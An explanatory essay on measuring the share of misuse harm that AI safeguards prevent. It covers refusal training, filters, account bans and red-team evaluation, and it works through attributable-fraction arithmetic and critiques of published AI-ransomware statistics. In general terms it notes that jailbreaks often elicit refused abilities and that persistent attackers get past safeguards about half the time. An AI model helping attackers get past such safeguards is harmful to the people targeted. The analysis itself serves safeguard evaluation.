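# Estimating how much of a harm an AI safeguard actually covers

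## What does it mean for a safeguard to cover part of a harm?

An AI misuse safeguard is a measure that makes it harder to use an AI system to hurt people. Companies that make chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train their models to refuse some requests, filter what users type and what the models produce, and close the accounts of customers they catch planning crimes. The crimes they aim to prevent range from fraud and hacking to biological attacks. People committed all of these before chatbots existed, and a criminal who is refused by one chatbot can try other tools, so a safeguard can only prevent part of a harm. A safeguard's coverage is the fraction of the harm it prevents.

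The size of the fraction matters because safeguards have drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, warns policymakers of a possible trade-off between stronger safeguards and useful models. For example, a filter that also blocks working virologists may be worth having if it prevents a lot of harm, but it is hard to defend if it prevents almost none.

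### Where safeguards act

Damage usually comes at the end of a series of steps. Security analysts call the steps of an attack a kill chain. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, advises developers to map these steps and look for the bottlenecks where AI help would matter most. A harm pathway extends this idea to include accidents. It is the sequence of steps from an actor's intention, or a system's fault, to damage in the world. A safeguard's channel is the part of the pathway on which it acts.

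A phishing gang sends messages in which it poses as a bank or a boss to get passwords and money. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), breaks such an attack into steps. The attacker scans social media for personal details, picks targets, writes each of them a tailored message, and uses the stolen passwords to get into accounts. If the gang uses a chatbot only to write the messages, the chatbot company's safeguards act only on that step.

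Some safeguards work before the gang types anything. One is withholding a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. If a company publishes them, anyone can run the model on a private machine, out of reach of filters and account bans, and retrain it until it stops refusing. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall weights after release. Withholding them does little by itself, but every other safeguard on that model depends on it. A company can also restrict access, for instance by opening a new model to vetted cybersecurity professionals before the general public. The gang would then have to pass the vetting or borrow the login of someone who had. Small, honest firms may fail the vetting too.

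Refusal training takes effect when a user makes a request. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of requests to decline, then use ratings from people or from other AI systems to reinforce the answers they want. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this changes how the model responds but doesn't remove the underlying ability, which is why a cleverly worded prompt (a "jailbreak") can often still elicit it.

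Input and output filters are usually smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that scan a model's requests and answers for forbidden content. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a current filter: when a classifier detects a safeguarded biology task, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability than Fable 5. A "blocked" user therefore still gets an answer, but from a model that cannot help a malicious user as much.

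Account bans come later, after staff and software spot a pattern across many exchanges, such as a customer asking for more and more specific attack techniques within an hour. By then the gang already has some of its messages, and it can open new accounts or spread its requests over several.

### Three shares of the same harm

Say the gang robs several hundred people in a year. Some answer a message the chatbot wrote. Others fall for a template the gang has used for years, or for a phone call.

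The involvement share is the fraction of harm in which anyone used AI at all, whether or not it made a difference. For the gang, it is the fraction of the year's takings that came from victims of chatbot-written messages. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives figures of this kind for complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Of 1,008,597 complaints, 22,364 mentioned AI, and those accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. The true involvement share is probably higher, because the count depends on victims noticing AI, and the FBI notes that many do not realize how far it may be involved.

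The attributable share is the fraction of harm that would not have happened without AI. Estimating it requires a baseline, which is the harm expected in a stated comparison world, here the same gang in the same year without AI. The gang would still send its old template or pay someone who writes well, and some of the people who fell for the chatbot's message would fall for that instead. The money they would have lost anyway counts toward the involvement share but not the attributable share. The attributable share includes only the losses the chatbot added: money from victims whose language nobody in the gang speaks, money from victims the gang would never have had time to write to, and the extra money that a better message persuaded other victims to send.

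Harm can depend on AI only if AI was used somewhere in the pathway, so the attributable share should not exceed the involvement share. It can appear to in practice, because records may miss AI involvement. If a gang buys a hacking kit that a stranger wrote with a chatbot, an investigator may well log the case as not involving AI.

Coverage, also called the preventable share, is the fraction of total harm that a safeguard prevents after accounting for its failures and attackers' switching. A perfect safeguard that took every AI tool away from the gang would return it to the baseline world, where it still robs people. The attributable share is therefore usually a ceiling on coverage. Real safeguards stay below it because some requests get through and a blocked gang may move to another company's model (substitution). A safeguard can exceed the ceiling if it also prevents some of the baseline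 harm. For example, a company that bans the gang and passes its details to the police might end the phone calls too.

The involvement share is the easiest of the three to observe, and given this ordering, coverage is unlikely to be large where that share is small. A large involvement share is much weaker evidence that coverage is large. If every fraudster drafted messages with a chatbot, but every victim would have fallen for the old template anyway, the involvement share would be 100% and the coverage of a perfect filter would be zero.

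The choice of baseline can raise or lower the estimate. A common comparison for models with published weights measures the risk that one release adds to that from all existing models and other technologies, which is called its marginal risk. This is a reasonable measure for the company deciding on the release, but it is a poor guide to AI's overall effect because, as Bengio and colleagues note, small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial one.

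### Why a block rate is not coverage

Developers often test a safeguard by collecting harmful requests, sending them to the system and reporting the fraction it stops, called the block rate. This differs from coverage, which is a fraction of the harm in the world. A filter that stops 99% of the test requests may prevent very little harm if most of the harm never passes through it. For example, the test doesn't include the gang's phone calls and old templates.

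A test set of harmful requests probably leaves out many of the requests that a phishing gang sends to a model. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no single step of a phishing attack is malicious in itself. A criminal's request for a persuasive email looks the same as a marketing department's. It is criminal because of the plan that connects the steps, which the attacker doesn't share with the model. An evaluator could not fairly include such a request in the test set, and a filter strict enough to block it would block the marketers too. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defenses have to come later in the attack, in email scanning, browser protections and staff training. That seems right for phishing, where the dangerous step is ordinary prose. It is less obvious for a task such as building a working pathogen, where the requests themselves may reveal more about their purpose.

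Attackers also retry. The *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update, an interim supplement on safeguards (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), reports that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still get past safeguards about half the time, although success rates have been falling. A test that sends each request only once would not measure the effect of retrying.

A block rate can also understate how much a safeguard helps. A filter with a mediocre block rate may prevent a lot of harm if it sits at a bottleneck, where the attacker needs a long run of correct answers and risks losing the account with each harmful question. Narayanan and Kapoor expect little from protections inside the model, but they grant that these protections make misuse harder for casual offenders. Some of those offenders will give up, and the block rate doesn't measure that effect.

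People who design these tests know that the results don't directly measure harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out how a developer could argue that a safeguarded assistant is acceptably safe, meaning that expected large-scale harm stays below a threshold. The argument draws on results from a red team, testers who play the attacker and try to get harmful requests fulfilled. The developer plots how many requests each tester gets fulfilled against the time spent, then adjusts the curves for things the exercise left out, such as account bans. Time spent is more informative than a block rate because it measures the obstacle an attacker faces. To estimate harm from these curves, the developer still has to make assumptions about how many attackers exist, how patient they are and what else they could use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety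 and Security* (2025) says that red teaming can show how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

Evidence from real use could fill the gap, but there is little of it. Bengio and colleagues call the limited evidence on how effective safeguards are across diverse real-world uses a key challenge for policymakers, and add that developers differ widely in how much they disclose. According to the 2025 update, part of the reason is that companies release models so quickly that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions or gather systematic data before the models and the attacks on them change. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how threat actors use AI, and observe that the best-known incident database draws on news reports, so it reflects any biases in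 which incidents become news.

### Choosing the unit and the period

None of the three shares has a definite meaning until someone decides what to count. In the FBI's figures for 2025, phishing and spoofing was the largest type of internet crime by number of complaints, with 191,561, compared with 72,984 for investment fraud. But investment fraud caused $8.65 billion in losses, while phishing caused $216 million and didn't make the FBI's list of the ten costliest crime types. A safeguard that eliminated phishing would therefore cover a large share of complaints but only a small share of losses. The result also depends on how crimes are classified. Fraudulent emails in a boss's name can contain phishing links, but the FBI lists these scams separately as business email compromise, with losses above $3 billion.

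Measuring harm in dollars also misses injuries that are not financial and losses that go uncounted. Sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish sexual images of the victim, produced 11,316 complaints from people under 20 and 6,121 from people over 60. The younger group reported losses of $1.3 million and the older group $14.9 million. Ranking safeguards by money saved would favor the older group and give almost no weight to the younger one, whose injury is mostly not financial. For ransomware, malicious software that locks a computer until the owner pays, the FBI warns that its loss figure is artificially low because it normally leaves out lost business, wages and equipment, and because some victims report no amount.

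The period over which the share is measured matters as much. Phishing complaints from people over 60 rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, so a share calculated from 2023 data would be badly out of date by 2025. The FBI's tables for that age group have no AI category before 2025, so they can't show even a crude trend in AI-related complaints.

The hardest choice is between measuring past harm and measuring expected future harm, which weights the damage from each possible outcome by its probability. A phishing filter addresses a harm with a long record of losses. If no one has yet killed anybody with a chatbot's help in virology, a filter on virology requests covers zero past deaths, and that figure will stay at zero every year until a disaster happens. The virology filter may still cover more expected harm, because a small chance of a very large epidemic may outweigh everything in the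 record. Anthropic gives this kind of reason for accepting the downsides of its biology filter, saying that misuse of Fable 5 in biology "could potentially be catastrophic."

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the expected figure because they find neither a useful class of past cases nor a precise model for AI risk. An insurer can estimate the risk of car accidents from the many past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from exact rules. Estimates of AI risk often differ by orders of magnitude. The objection is a good reason to distrust any single number for the virology filter's coverage, but it does not make past harm a safer measure. A company that drops the filter because no harm has been recorded is also relying on a probability, without stating it.

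## How is the share calculated?

The arithmetic is the same for past losses and for expected ones, and it comes from epidemiology. In 1953 Morton Levin wanted to know how much lung cancer was due to smoking, which meant comparing the cases that occurred with the cases that would have occurred if nobody smoked. If H is the harm that happened and H₀ is the baseline harm, the attributable share is:

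AF = (H − H₀) / H

AF stands for attributable fraction, the usual name in epidemiology. Nobody can observe H₀, so researchers reconstruct it from things they can estimate.

### Two formulas for the attributable share

Levin's formula is:

AF = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

In Levin's case, p was the fraction of people who smoke, and RR, the relative risk, was a smoker's risk of lung cancer divided by a non-smoker's. For attackers, p is the fraction who use AI, and RR is the average harm those attackers do with AI divided by the average harm they would do without it. A person either gets lung cancer or doesn't, but attackers do varying amounts of damage, so RR compares amounts of harm instead of probabilities.

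In this invented example, 100 attackers would each do one unit of harm a year without AI (a unit could be $10,000). Forty use AI, which multiplies their harm by 1.5, so they do 60 units. The other 60 attackers also do 60 units, for a total of 120. Without AI the total would have been 100, so AI accounts for 20 of the 120 units, or 16.7%. Levin's formula gives the same answer, since p(RR − 1) is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and 0.2 / 1.2 is 16.7%.

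To use this formula an investigator has to know how many attackers there are, including those who never touch AI. Miettinen (1974), in *Proportion of disease caused or prevented by a given exposure*, gives a version that starts from the cases instead:

AF = p_c(RR − 1) / RR

For patients, p_c is the fraction of cases that occur in exposed people, and for attackers it is the involvement share. In the example, that is 60 units out of 120, or 50%. The other factor, (RR − 1) / RR, is the fraction of AI users' harm that AI added. With an RR of 1.5 it is one third, and a third of 50% is again 16.7%. This version suits incident data better because investigators see attacks but rarely see the attackers.

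Both formulas depend on what counts as using AI. Suppose an investigator also counts 40 attackers whose only AI was a spell-checker that made no difference to their harm. The involvement share rises from 50% to 83%, while the average RR among AI users falls to 1.25 and the attributable share stays at 16.7%. The attributable share isn't always so stable. Levine (2006) points out in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* that a researcher who treated being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer could report an attributable fraction of 100%. Counting every attacker who used a computer would likewise give an attributable share of 100% for cybercrime.

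### From the attributable share to coverage

Levine's main argument is that an attributable fraction is a preventable fraction only if somebody can name an intervention that lowers exposed people's risk to that of unexposed people and changes nothing else. In Levine's example, persuading people to eat differently and mass liposuction would both reduce obesity but would have very different effects on mortality. For AI misuse, the intervention is a particular safeguard.

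To get from the attributable share to coverage, the example needs three more numbers. Say 60% of the harm that AI adds runs through guarded models, meaning models with safeguards. The safeguard stops 70% of that, and half of those it stops switch successfully to something else. Of the 20 units that AI added, 12 run through guarded models. The safeguard stops 8.4 of them, 4.2 come back through switching, and 4.2 stay prevented. That is 3.5% of the total of 120:

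coverage = 16.7% × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 3.5%

Each multiplication depends on assumptions. Calculating the 16.7% requires assuming that, without AI, its users would have done as much harm as everyone else, and that attackers don't affect each other. If one gang loses its chatbot and a rival robs the victims the first gang would have reached, removing AI prevents less harm than the formula implies.

The 60% has to be a share of the harm that AI adds, which may differ a lot from a share of AI use. Guarded models could receive most of the criminal requests but account for little of the added harm if the attackers who gain most from AI run open-weight models on their own machines.

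The 70% is also a share of harm, not a block rate. If the filter stops seven attackers out of ten, but the three who get past it account for three quarters of the added harm, then it stops only 25% of that harm. Coverage drops from 3.5% to 1.25%.

Multiplying by a half assumes that an attacker who switches regains all the benefit AI gave, and that an attacker who fails to switch falls back to the baseline. If the substitute were a weaker model that gave half the benefit, coverage would rise to 5.25%. If some of the blocked attackers gave up crime, the safeguard would also prevent part of the baseline harm. The fraction also has to apply to the people the filter stops, who may be worse than average at finding a substitute.

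All of these inputs describe a world in which the safeguard is not yet running. Miettinen makes the equivalent point about preventive treatments, where the denominator has to include the cases the treatment prevented, even though nobody can observe them. An analyst who uses figures from after the safeguard is running will underestimate its coverage, and the error is larger for more effective safeguards. Once the filter in the example is running, total harm is 115.8 units. AI adds 15.8 of those, but only 3.6 of the added units still pass through guarded models, because the filter has removed or displaced the rest. With these figures, the analyst would calculate coverage as 3.6 / 115.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 1.1%, which is less than a third of the true figure.

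### Why shares can add up to more than 100%

Suppose a ransomware gang got into a victim's network with a stolen password, used a chatbot to write the program that locked the files because nobody in the gang could code, and collected the ransom through a cryptocurrency exchange. If the gang had no substitute for the password, the chatbot or the exchange, removing any one of them would have prevented the whole attack. Each therefore has an attributable share of 100%, and the three shares add up to 300%.

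*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) explains the same effect with hypothetical cancer rates. Among people who both smoke and drink, 12 per 100,000 get head and neck cancer each year. Among people who only drink, the rate is 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases, or 75%. Among people who only smoke, the rate is 4, so drinking accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. The two shares overlap because some of the cases needed both causes. Since a case can have any number of necessary causes, the sum of the shares has no upper limit.

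The shares of a harm attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%, because a single case can have several causes. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Some critics replied by adding up the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40% was left. Rothman and Greenland call this rebuttal fallacious because it assumes that every case has only one cause. It would be just as wrong to argue that if weak passwords account for 80% of break-ins, AI can account for at most 20%.

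*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* makes the shares add up to exactly 100% by giving each combination of causes its own weight. This avoids double counting, but it doesn't measure what a safeguard's designer wants to know, which is how many cases removing one cause would prevent. Removing a cause prevents every case that needed it, including those that also needed other causes.

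Coverage figures for several safeguards can't simply be added together. Miettinen shows that if two measures work independently and prevent fractions a and b of a harm, together they prevent 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). A chatbot filter that covers 30% and an email filter that covers 40% would together cover 58%, because the chatbot filter would already have prevented some of the messages the email filter would otherwise catch.

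Two safeguards can also prevent more harm together than the sum of what each prevents alone. If a phishing gang can get equally good messages from a chatbot or a hired writer, removing both ends the scheme, but removing only one prevents nothing. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, use the term "competitive action" for cases like this, where either of two exposures is enough to produce the outcome. A safeguard with zero coverage today may therefore become valuable once somebody closes the other route.

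### When AI users differ from other attackers

In the running example, all 100 attackers were equally harmful before AI. In reality, skilled attackers may adopt AI first, and they would do more harm than others even without it. Epidemiologists call this problem confounding.

In a modified version of the example, 20 of the 40 AI users are skilled and would each do two units of harm without AI. Everyone else would still do one. AI still multiplies each user's harm by 1.5. The AI users do 90 units and the non-users 60, for a total of 150. Without AI the total would have been 120, so the true attributable share is 30 / 150, or 20%.

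A direct comparison of the two groups shows that AI users do 2.25 units of harm each and non-users do one. With 2.25 as RR, Levin's formula gives 33.3%, which is far too high because the ratio includes the effect of the AI users' greater skill. Even if the analyst uses the true ratio of 1.5, Levin's formula gives 16.7%, which is too low because the AI users would do more harm than average even without AI. Miettinen's formula with the true ratio gives the right answer of 20%, since the AI users do 60% of the harm and AI causes a third of that.

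Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction*, show how to get the correct result when the exposed share of cases is unknown. Their method uses the direct comparison (2.25 here) to work out how much of the harm the exposed group does, and the causal ratio (1.5) to work out how much of that the exposure added. They also note that the bias in Levin's formula is generally small if the ratio is causal. In their example on high blood pressure, the formula gives 18.4% when the true share is 20%. Using the direct comparison in the formula instead can mislead more seriously. If beginners adopted AI first, it could make AI appear to reduce harm.

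AI may also help some people much more than others, so the RR in Miettinen's formula has to be an average over the people who actually use AI, weighted by the harm they would do without it. Suppose AI triples the harm done by the 20 ordinary users but increases the harm done by the 20 skilled users by only 10%. The correct average is then about 1.7, and the attributable share is 27%. A researcher who tested only ordinary users would find a ratio of 3 and overestimate the share at 42%. Ferguson and colleagues warn that researchers often measure a ratio in one population and apply it to another, which works only if the ratio is the same in both.

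Some people might attempt an attack only because AI makes it look feasible. They would have done no harm without AI, so calculating an individual RR for them would require dividing by zero, but the definition (H − H₀) / H still works. If ten such people join the original 100 attackers and each does one unit of harm, total harm rises from 120 to 130 while the baseline stays at 100, so the attributable share rises from 16.7% to 23.1%. A study that tells volunteers to attempt a task will miss this effect because it doesn't measure whether they would have chosen to attempt it.

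### Attacks that AI only brings forward

*Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) distinguishes two meanings of "attributable" that people often confuse. An excess case is one that would not have occurred by the end of the study period without the exposure. An etiologic case is one that the exposure helped cause, even if it only made the disease occur sooner. Etiologic cases include every excess case, along with many that would have occurred by the end of the period anyway.

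Their example is a group of soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukemia, compared with 18 who would have done so without the radiation. The radiation might have caused six cases and not affected the other 18, in which case both fractions are 25%. Or it might have made every case arrive five years early, bringing six of them into the 20-year period. The excess fraction is then still 25%, but the etiologic fraction is 100% because the radiation harmed all 24 soldiers. The number of cases is the same either way, and a larger study would not help to tell the two possibilities apart.

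Suppose a city has 24 break-ins to company networks in a year and would have had 18 without AI. AI may have enabled six otherwise impossible attacks, or it may have sped up all 24. The attributable share, as defined for safeguards, counts only excess harm. In the running example, this share is 16.7%, and AI was involved in 50% of the harm. The share of harm that AI helped cause could lie anywhere between those two figures, provided AI never prevented any harm.

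The excess share is the right one for a company that wants to know how much less harm there would be this year, but it depends heavily on the length of the period. Greenland and Robins give the example of people born in 1860 who caught rabies. The disease killed all of them, but 120 years after infection its excess mortality is zero, because they would all have been dead by then anyway. Likewise, an attack that AI brings forward from August to March counts as excess harm if the period ends in June, but not if it ends in December. If defenders could have used those five months to fix the flaw, the delay matters, and an attributable share measures it poorly. For diseases, Greenland and Robins suggest estimating the years of life lost. The equivalent for attacks would be how much earlier AI makes them happen.

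When an exposure speeds up harm, the result also depends on whether RR compares totals or rates. In another of their examples, an exposure halves everyone's remaining lifetime. This doubles the death rate, and putting an RR of 2 into the formula gives 50%. But the exposure hastened every death, so the etiologic fraction is 100%, while the excess fraction over a period equal to the average unexposed lifetime is 27%. Similarly, an analyst who hears that AI makes hackers "twice as fast" can't calculate AI's share of the harm without knowing how many targets the hackers would have reached in the same period without AI.

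### What a randomized trial can't identify

A randomized trial removes confounding because chance decides who gets AI. Suppose researchers give AI to 1,000 volunteers and withhold it from another 1,000. If 300 succeed at a simulated attack with AI and 200 succeed without it, the risk ratio (RR) is 1.5. AI adds 100 successes per 1,000 people, but the trial can't show how many people AI helped.

AI may have helped 100 people who would otherwise have failed, and made no difference to anyone else. Or it may have helped all 300 people who succeeded with it, each of whom would have failed alone, and misled another 200 who would have succeeded alone. Either way, the researchers would see 300 successes in the group with AI and 200 in the group without it. The fraction of people that AI helped is therefore between 10% and 30%. Adding volunteers won't narrow this range, because nobody can attempt the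 same task for the first time both with AI and without it.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive the corresponding limits for a single case. If someone used AI and succeeded, the probability that they would have failed without it is at least 1 − 1/RR, which is 33% here. It equals 33% only if AI never causes anyone to fail. Otherwise it can be higher, up to 100% with these numbers. Courts have often required an RR above 2 before holding someone responsible for a harm, because the probability of causation must then exceed one half. However, an RR of 1.5 does not establish that AI probably made no difference to a particular attack.

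Kallus proves in *What's the Harm?* that sorting participants by their characteristics can narrow the range, but that the exact fraction is knowable only in special cases, such as when everyone of a given type has the same outcome under one of the two conditions. Suppose a quarter of the volunteers are trained hackers, who succeed 80% of the time without AI and 90% with it. The rest never succeed without AI and succeed 10% of the time with it. The overall results are still 200 and 300 successes per 1,000. But AI can't have caused any untrained person to fail, because they would all have failed without it, and at most 20% of the trained people could have benefited, because the others would have succeeded anyway. The range narrows from 10–30% to 10–12.5%.

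Data on what people choose outside the trial can also help. Tian and Pearl describe a hypothetical drug trial with 16 deaths per 1,000 people who take the drug and 14 per 1,000 who don't, so the drug seems to account for only 12.5% of deaths among those who take it. In everyday use, only 2 in 1,000 of those who choose the drug die. But deaths among people who avoid it equal the total number the trial would predict for the whole population if nobody took the drug. This means that none of those who chose the drug would have died without it, so it caused all of their deaths. People who choose to attack with AI may differ from trial volunteers in the same way, and records of who uses it could change what a trial's results imply.

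The uncertainty about individuals doesn't affect the coverage of a safeguard that takes AI away from everyone in the trial, because successes would fall from 300 to 200 per 1,000 in either story. It does matter for a filter that stops only some users. In the story where AI misled 200 people, a filter that blocked only its useful answers would prevent all 300 successes, and the misled people would still fail.

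### How far the 3.5% moves

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their values in the original example. The ranges are illustrative, but each value is plausible for some type of attack.

| Input | Value in the example | Low value | Coverage | High value | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers who use AI (p) | 40% | 20% | 1.9% | 80% | 6.0% |
| Multiplier on their harm (RR) | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8% | 3 | 9.3% |
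| Added harm that runs through guarded models | 60% | 30% | 1.8% | 90% | 5.3% |
| Part of that harm the safeguard stops | 70% | 40% | 2.0% | 95% | 4.8% |
| Stopped attackers who switch successfully | 50% | 90% | 0.7% | 10% | 6.3% |

Over these ranges, coverage depends most on the multiplier and the switching rate, and least on the block rate, which developers measure most often. A filter that stopped everything would raise coverage only from 3.5% to 5%, while cutting successful switching from 50% to 25% would raise it to 5.25%.

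Coverage is about 0.02% if every input takes its low value and 47% if every input takes its high value. These extremes are unlikely, but an analyst who is unsure of all five inputs should not report 3.5% without a wide range around it.

The inputs can also affect each other. Suppose raising the filter's block rate from 70% to 90% led more attackers to learn about unguarded models, which increased successful switching from 50% to 70%. Coverage would then fall from 3.5% to 2.7%.

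## How many cyberattacks involve AI?

Security companies publish figures for the involvement share every few months, and these figures range from about 2% to 84%. Much of that spread comes from differences in who did the counting and what they accepted as a sign of AI, so the method behind each figure matters more than the figure itself.

### The 80% ransomware figure

The best-known figure comes from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025), a working paper by two researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two employees of the security company Safe Security. The paper's summary states that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks" in 2023 and 2024. The precise count was 2,272 of 2,811 attacks, or 80.83%.

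Siegel and colleagues got the 2,272 by labeling eight ransomware groups as AI-enabled and counting every attack by those groups. LockBit contributed 815, RansomHub 548 and Akira 314, and the totals for all eight add up to 2,272. If LockBit had used a chatbot only once, to edit a ransom note, this method would still have counted all 815 of its attacks as AI-driven.

The denominator is also odd. A later table in the paper lists ten "AI Associated" groups, which are the same eight plus Play and Medusa. Their attacks in 2024 alone add up to 2,811, which the paper gives as the total number of recorded ransomware events in the period. So the 80.83% appears to be the eight groups' share of attacks by these ten groups, not their share of all ransomware attacks. If all ten groups were associated with AI, as the table's heading indicates, the same method would have given 100%.

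The evidence for the labels is weak. For LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta, which together account for three quarters of the 2,272 attacks, the paper cites advisories from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Gooding (2025) pointed out in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of those advisories mentions AI. For Akira, the paper cites a web page predicting that the group would begin AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period studied. Only FunkSec, with 74 attacks, has a citation whose title describes the group as already powered by AI.

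Two security researchers, Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins, publicly criticized the paper in October 2025. Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, wrote that the paper described almost every major one as using AI "without any evidence," according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). Hutchins objected that "used AI" meant only that a group was known to use AI for anything, and that the paper never explained how its authors knew even that. Both also complained about outdated examples. The paper credits Emotet, which Beaumont said had not existed for years, with "AI-like features," and it calls the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya AI-powered. None of these three is included in the count of 2,811, but they show how loosely the paper uses the term.

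MIT Sloan took the paper down at the end of that month and posted a note saying an update was coming. Siegel told reporters that the main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it." Techzine reported that critics also saw a possible conflict of interest, because two MIT professors sit on the board of Safe Security, which was funding the collaboration. By then the number had been circulating for months. In September, Sivesind (2025) had told security professionals in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that it rested on "comprehensive, real-world data."

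Beaumont also made the opposite claim, that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing." Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes the evidence, which is that people who respond to attacks keep finding the same old ways in, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices at the edge of a network. This is a good argument that AI doesn't yet run whole attacks, but a weaker argument that AI is absent, because a responder who finds a stolen password usually can't tell whether a chatbot helped write the program that stole it.

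### What victims can observe

A year later, a survey of victims produced a similar number. Semperis, which sells protection for login systems, published its *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026) in October and gave the result as "84% of attacks weaponized AI in some way." The headline of CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) also refers to attacks, but the story's first sentence gives the figure as 84% of surveyed victims. The share of attacks and the share of victims can differ because attackers had targeted 69% of the respondents more than once within a year. If every victim suffered five attacks and noticed AI in one of them, 100% of victims would have noticed AI, but in only 20% of attacks.

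The previous edition, Semperis (2025), covered nearly 1,500 organizations, and a sample of that size keeps random error to a few percentage points. The wording is a bigger worry, because "in some way" could cover anything from a deepfake phone call to an email that merely reads as if AI wrote it, and the summary of the 2026 results doesn't include the survey question. The summary does report that 40% of respondents were victims of an "AI-based" attack, and that 44% of ransomware victims said attackers had exploited the victims' own AI agents or systems. These add up to 84, the same as the headline figure. That may be a coincidence, but if Semperis combined them to get its headline, about half of it concerns criminals who abused the victim's AI and may have used none of their own. A filter on the attacker's chatbot would not prevent those attacks.

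A ransomware victim sees the message that let the intruder in, the program that locked the files, the ransom note and whatever the network logged, but not what the attacker did on their own computer. A cloned voice on the phone is a fairly good sign of AI, but fluent prose isn't, because many people can write well without it. An attacker who asked a chatbot to debug the file-locking program may leave no trace of it.

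Victims can therefore be wrong in both directions, and their errors can swamp the answer:

reported share = hit rate × true share + false alarm rate × (1 − true share)

The hit rate is the fraction of AI-assisted attacks that victims report as such, and the false alarm rate is the fraction of other attacks that they wrongly report as AI-assisted. Suppose AI played a part in 40% of attacks, and victims reported it in 90% of those but also in 80% of the others, because they assume every criminal now uses AI. In a survey, victims would report AI in 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 84% of attacks. The result would be the same if AI played a part in 84% of attacks and victims were always right. To tell these cases apart, researchers need some attacks where they know from another source, such as a gang member's seized laptop, whether AI was involved.

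In Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), another survey of security staff, 65% of ransomware victims "confirmed AI use made the attack more effective." This is even harder for victims to know, because they would have to compare the attack with the same attack carried out without AI. Palmer (2026) reported the finding in *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*, where "say" is more accurate than "confirmed."

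IBM's annual study of data breaches gives a much lower figure. Attackers used AI in one in four breaches, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). That is 56% more than in the study's 2025 edition, which implies a share of about 16% that year. The study covered 602 organizations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The article also puts AI-written social engineering at "45 percent of attacks." Since attackers used AI in only a quarter of breaches, this presumably means 45% of that quarter, or about 11% of all breaches.

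The lowest figure comes from the FBI's 2025 data, in which 2.2% of complaints about internet crime mentioned AI. Many of those complaints come from individuals who lost money to a scam. People filing a complaint may also have no reason to mention AI, whereas survey respondents are asked about it. The gap between 2% and 84% is therefore weak evidence about whether companies encounter more AI in attacks than individuals do.

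Some companies publish only growth rates. CrowdStrike, another security company, counted 89% more AI-enabled operations in 2025 than in 2024, according to TechBriefly (2026). If the total number of attacks stayed the same, the share involving AI could have risen from 1% to 1.9% or from 40% to 76%. A company's count will also rise when it starts looking for AI, even if attackers haven't changed anything.

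### What an AI company can observe

An AI company can read what an attacker asks its model, which no victim can. It usually can't see what happened afterwards.

The largest public dataset of this kind appeared in Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecom company's annual Data Breach Investigations Report. Verizon collects cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensics firms, police forces and insurance brokers, and this edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Because victims might not notice an attacker's use of AI, Verizon's analysts turned to Anthropic, which supplied data on 793 threat actors it had taken action against for breaking its rules between March 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic matched their activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attack techniques. The median actor sought help with about 15 techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50.

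Verizon then checked how unusual those techniques were by counting the known malicious programs and hacking tools that perform each one. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the 9,897 observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Most of these actors were getting help with things that existing tools already do, which suggests that many had substitutes, though perhaps slower or clumsier ones. Verizon acknowledges that this method would miss a truly new technique, because a technique has to be in the catalog to count as rare.

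AI involvement in an attack doesn't necessarily mean that AI made the attack more likely to succeed. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network. Yet the share of breaches that began with phishing has barely changed in recent years, which Verizon takes as a sign that AI may not be raising the success rate against the organizations in its data. That inference could be wrong, because if breaches through every method of entry grew at the same rate, phishing's share would stay flat while the number of victims rose.

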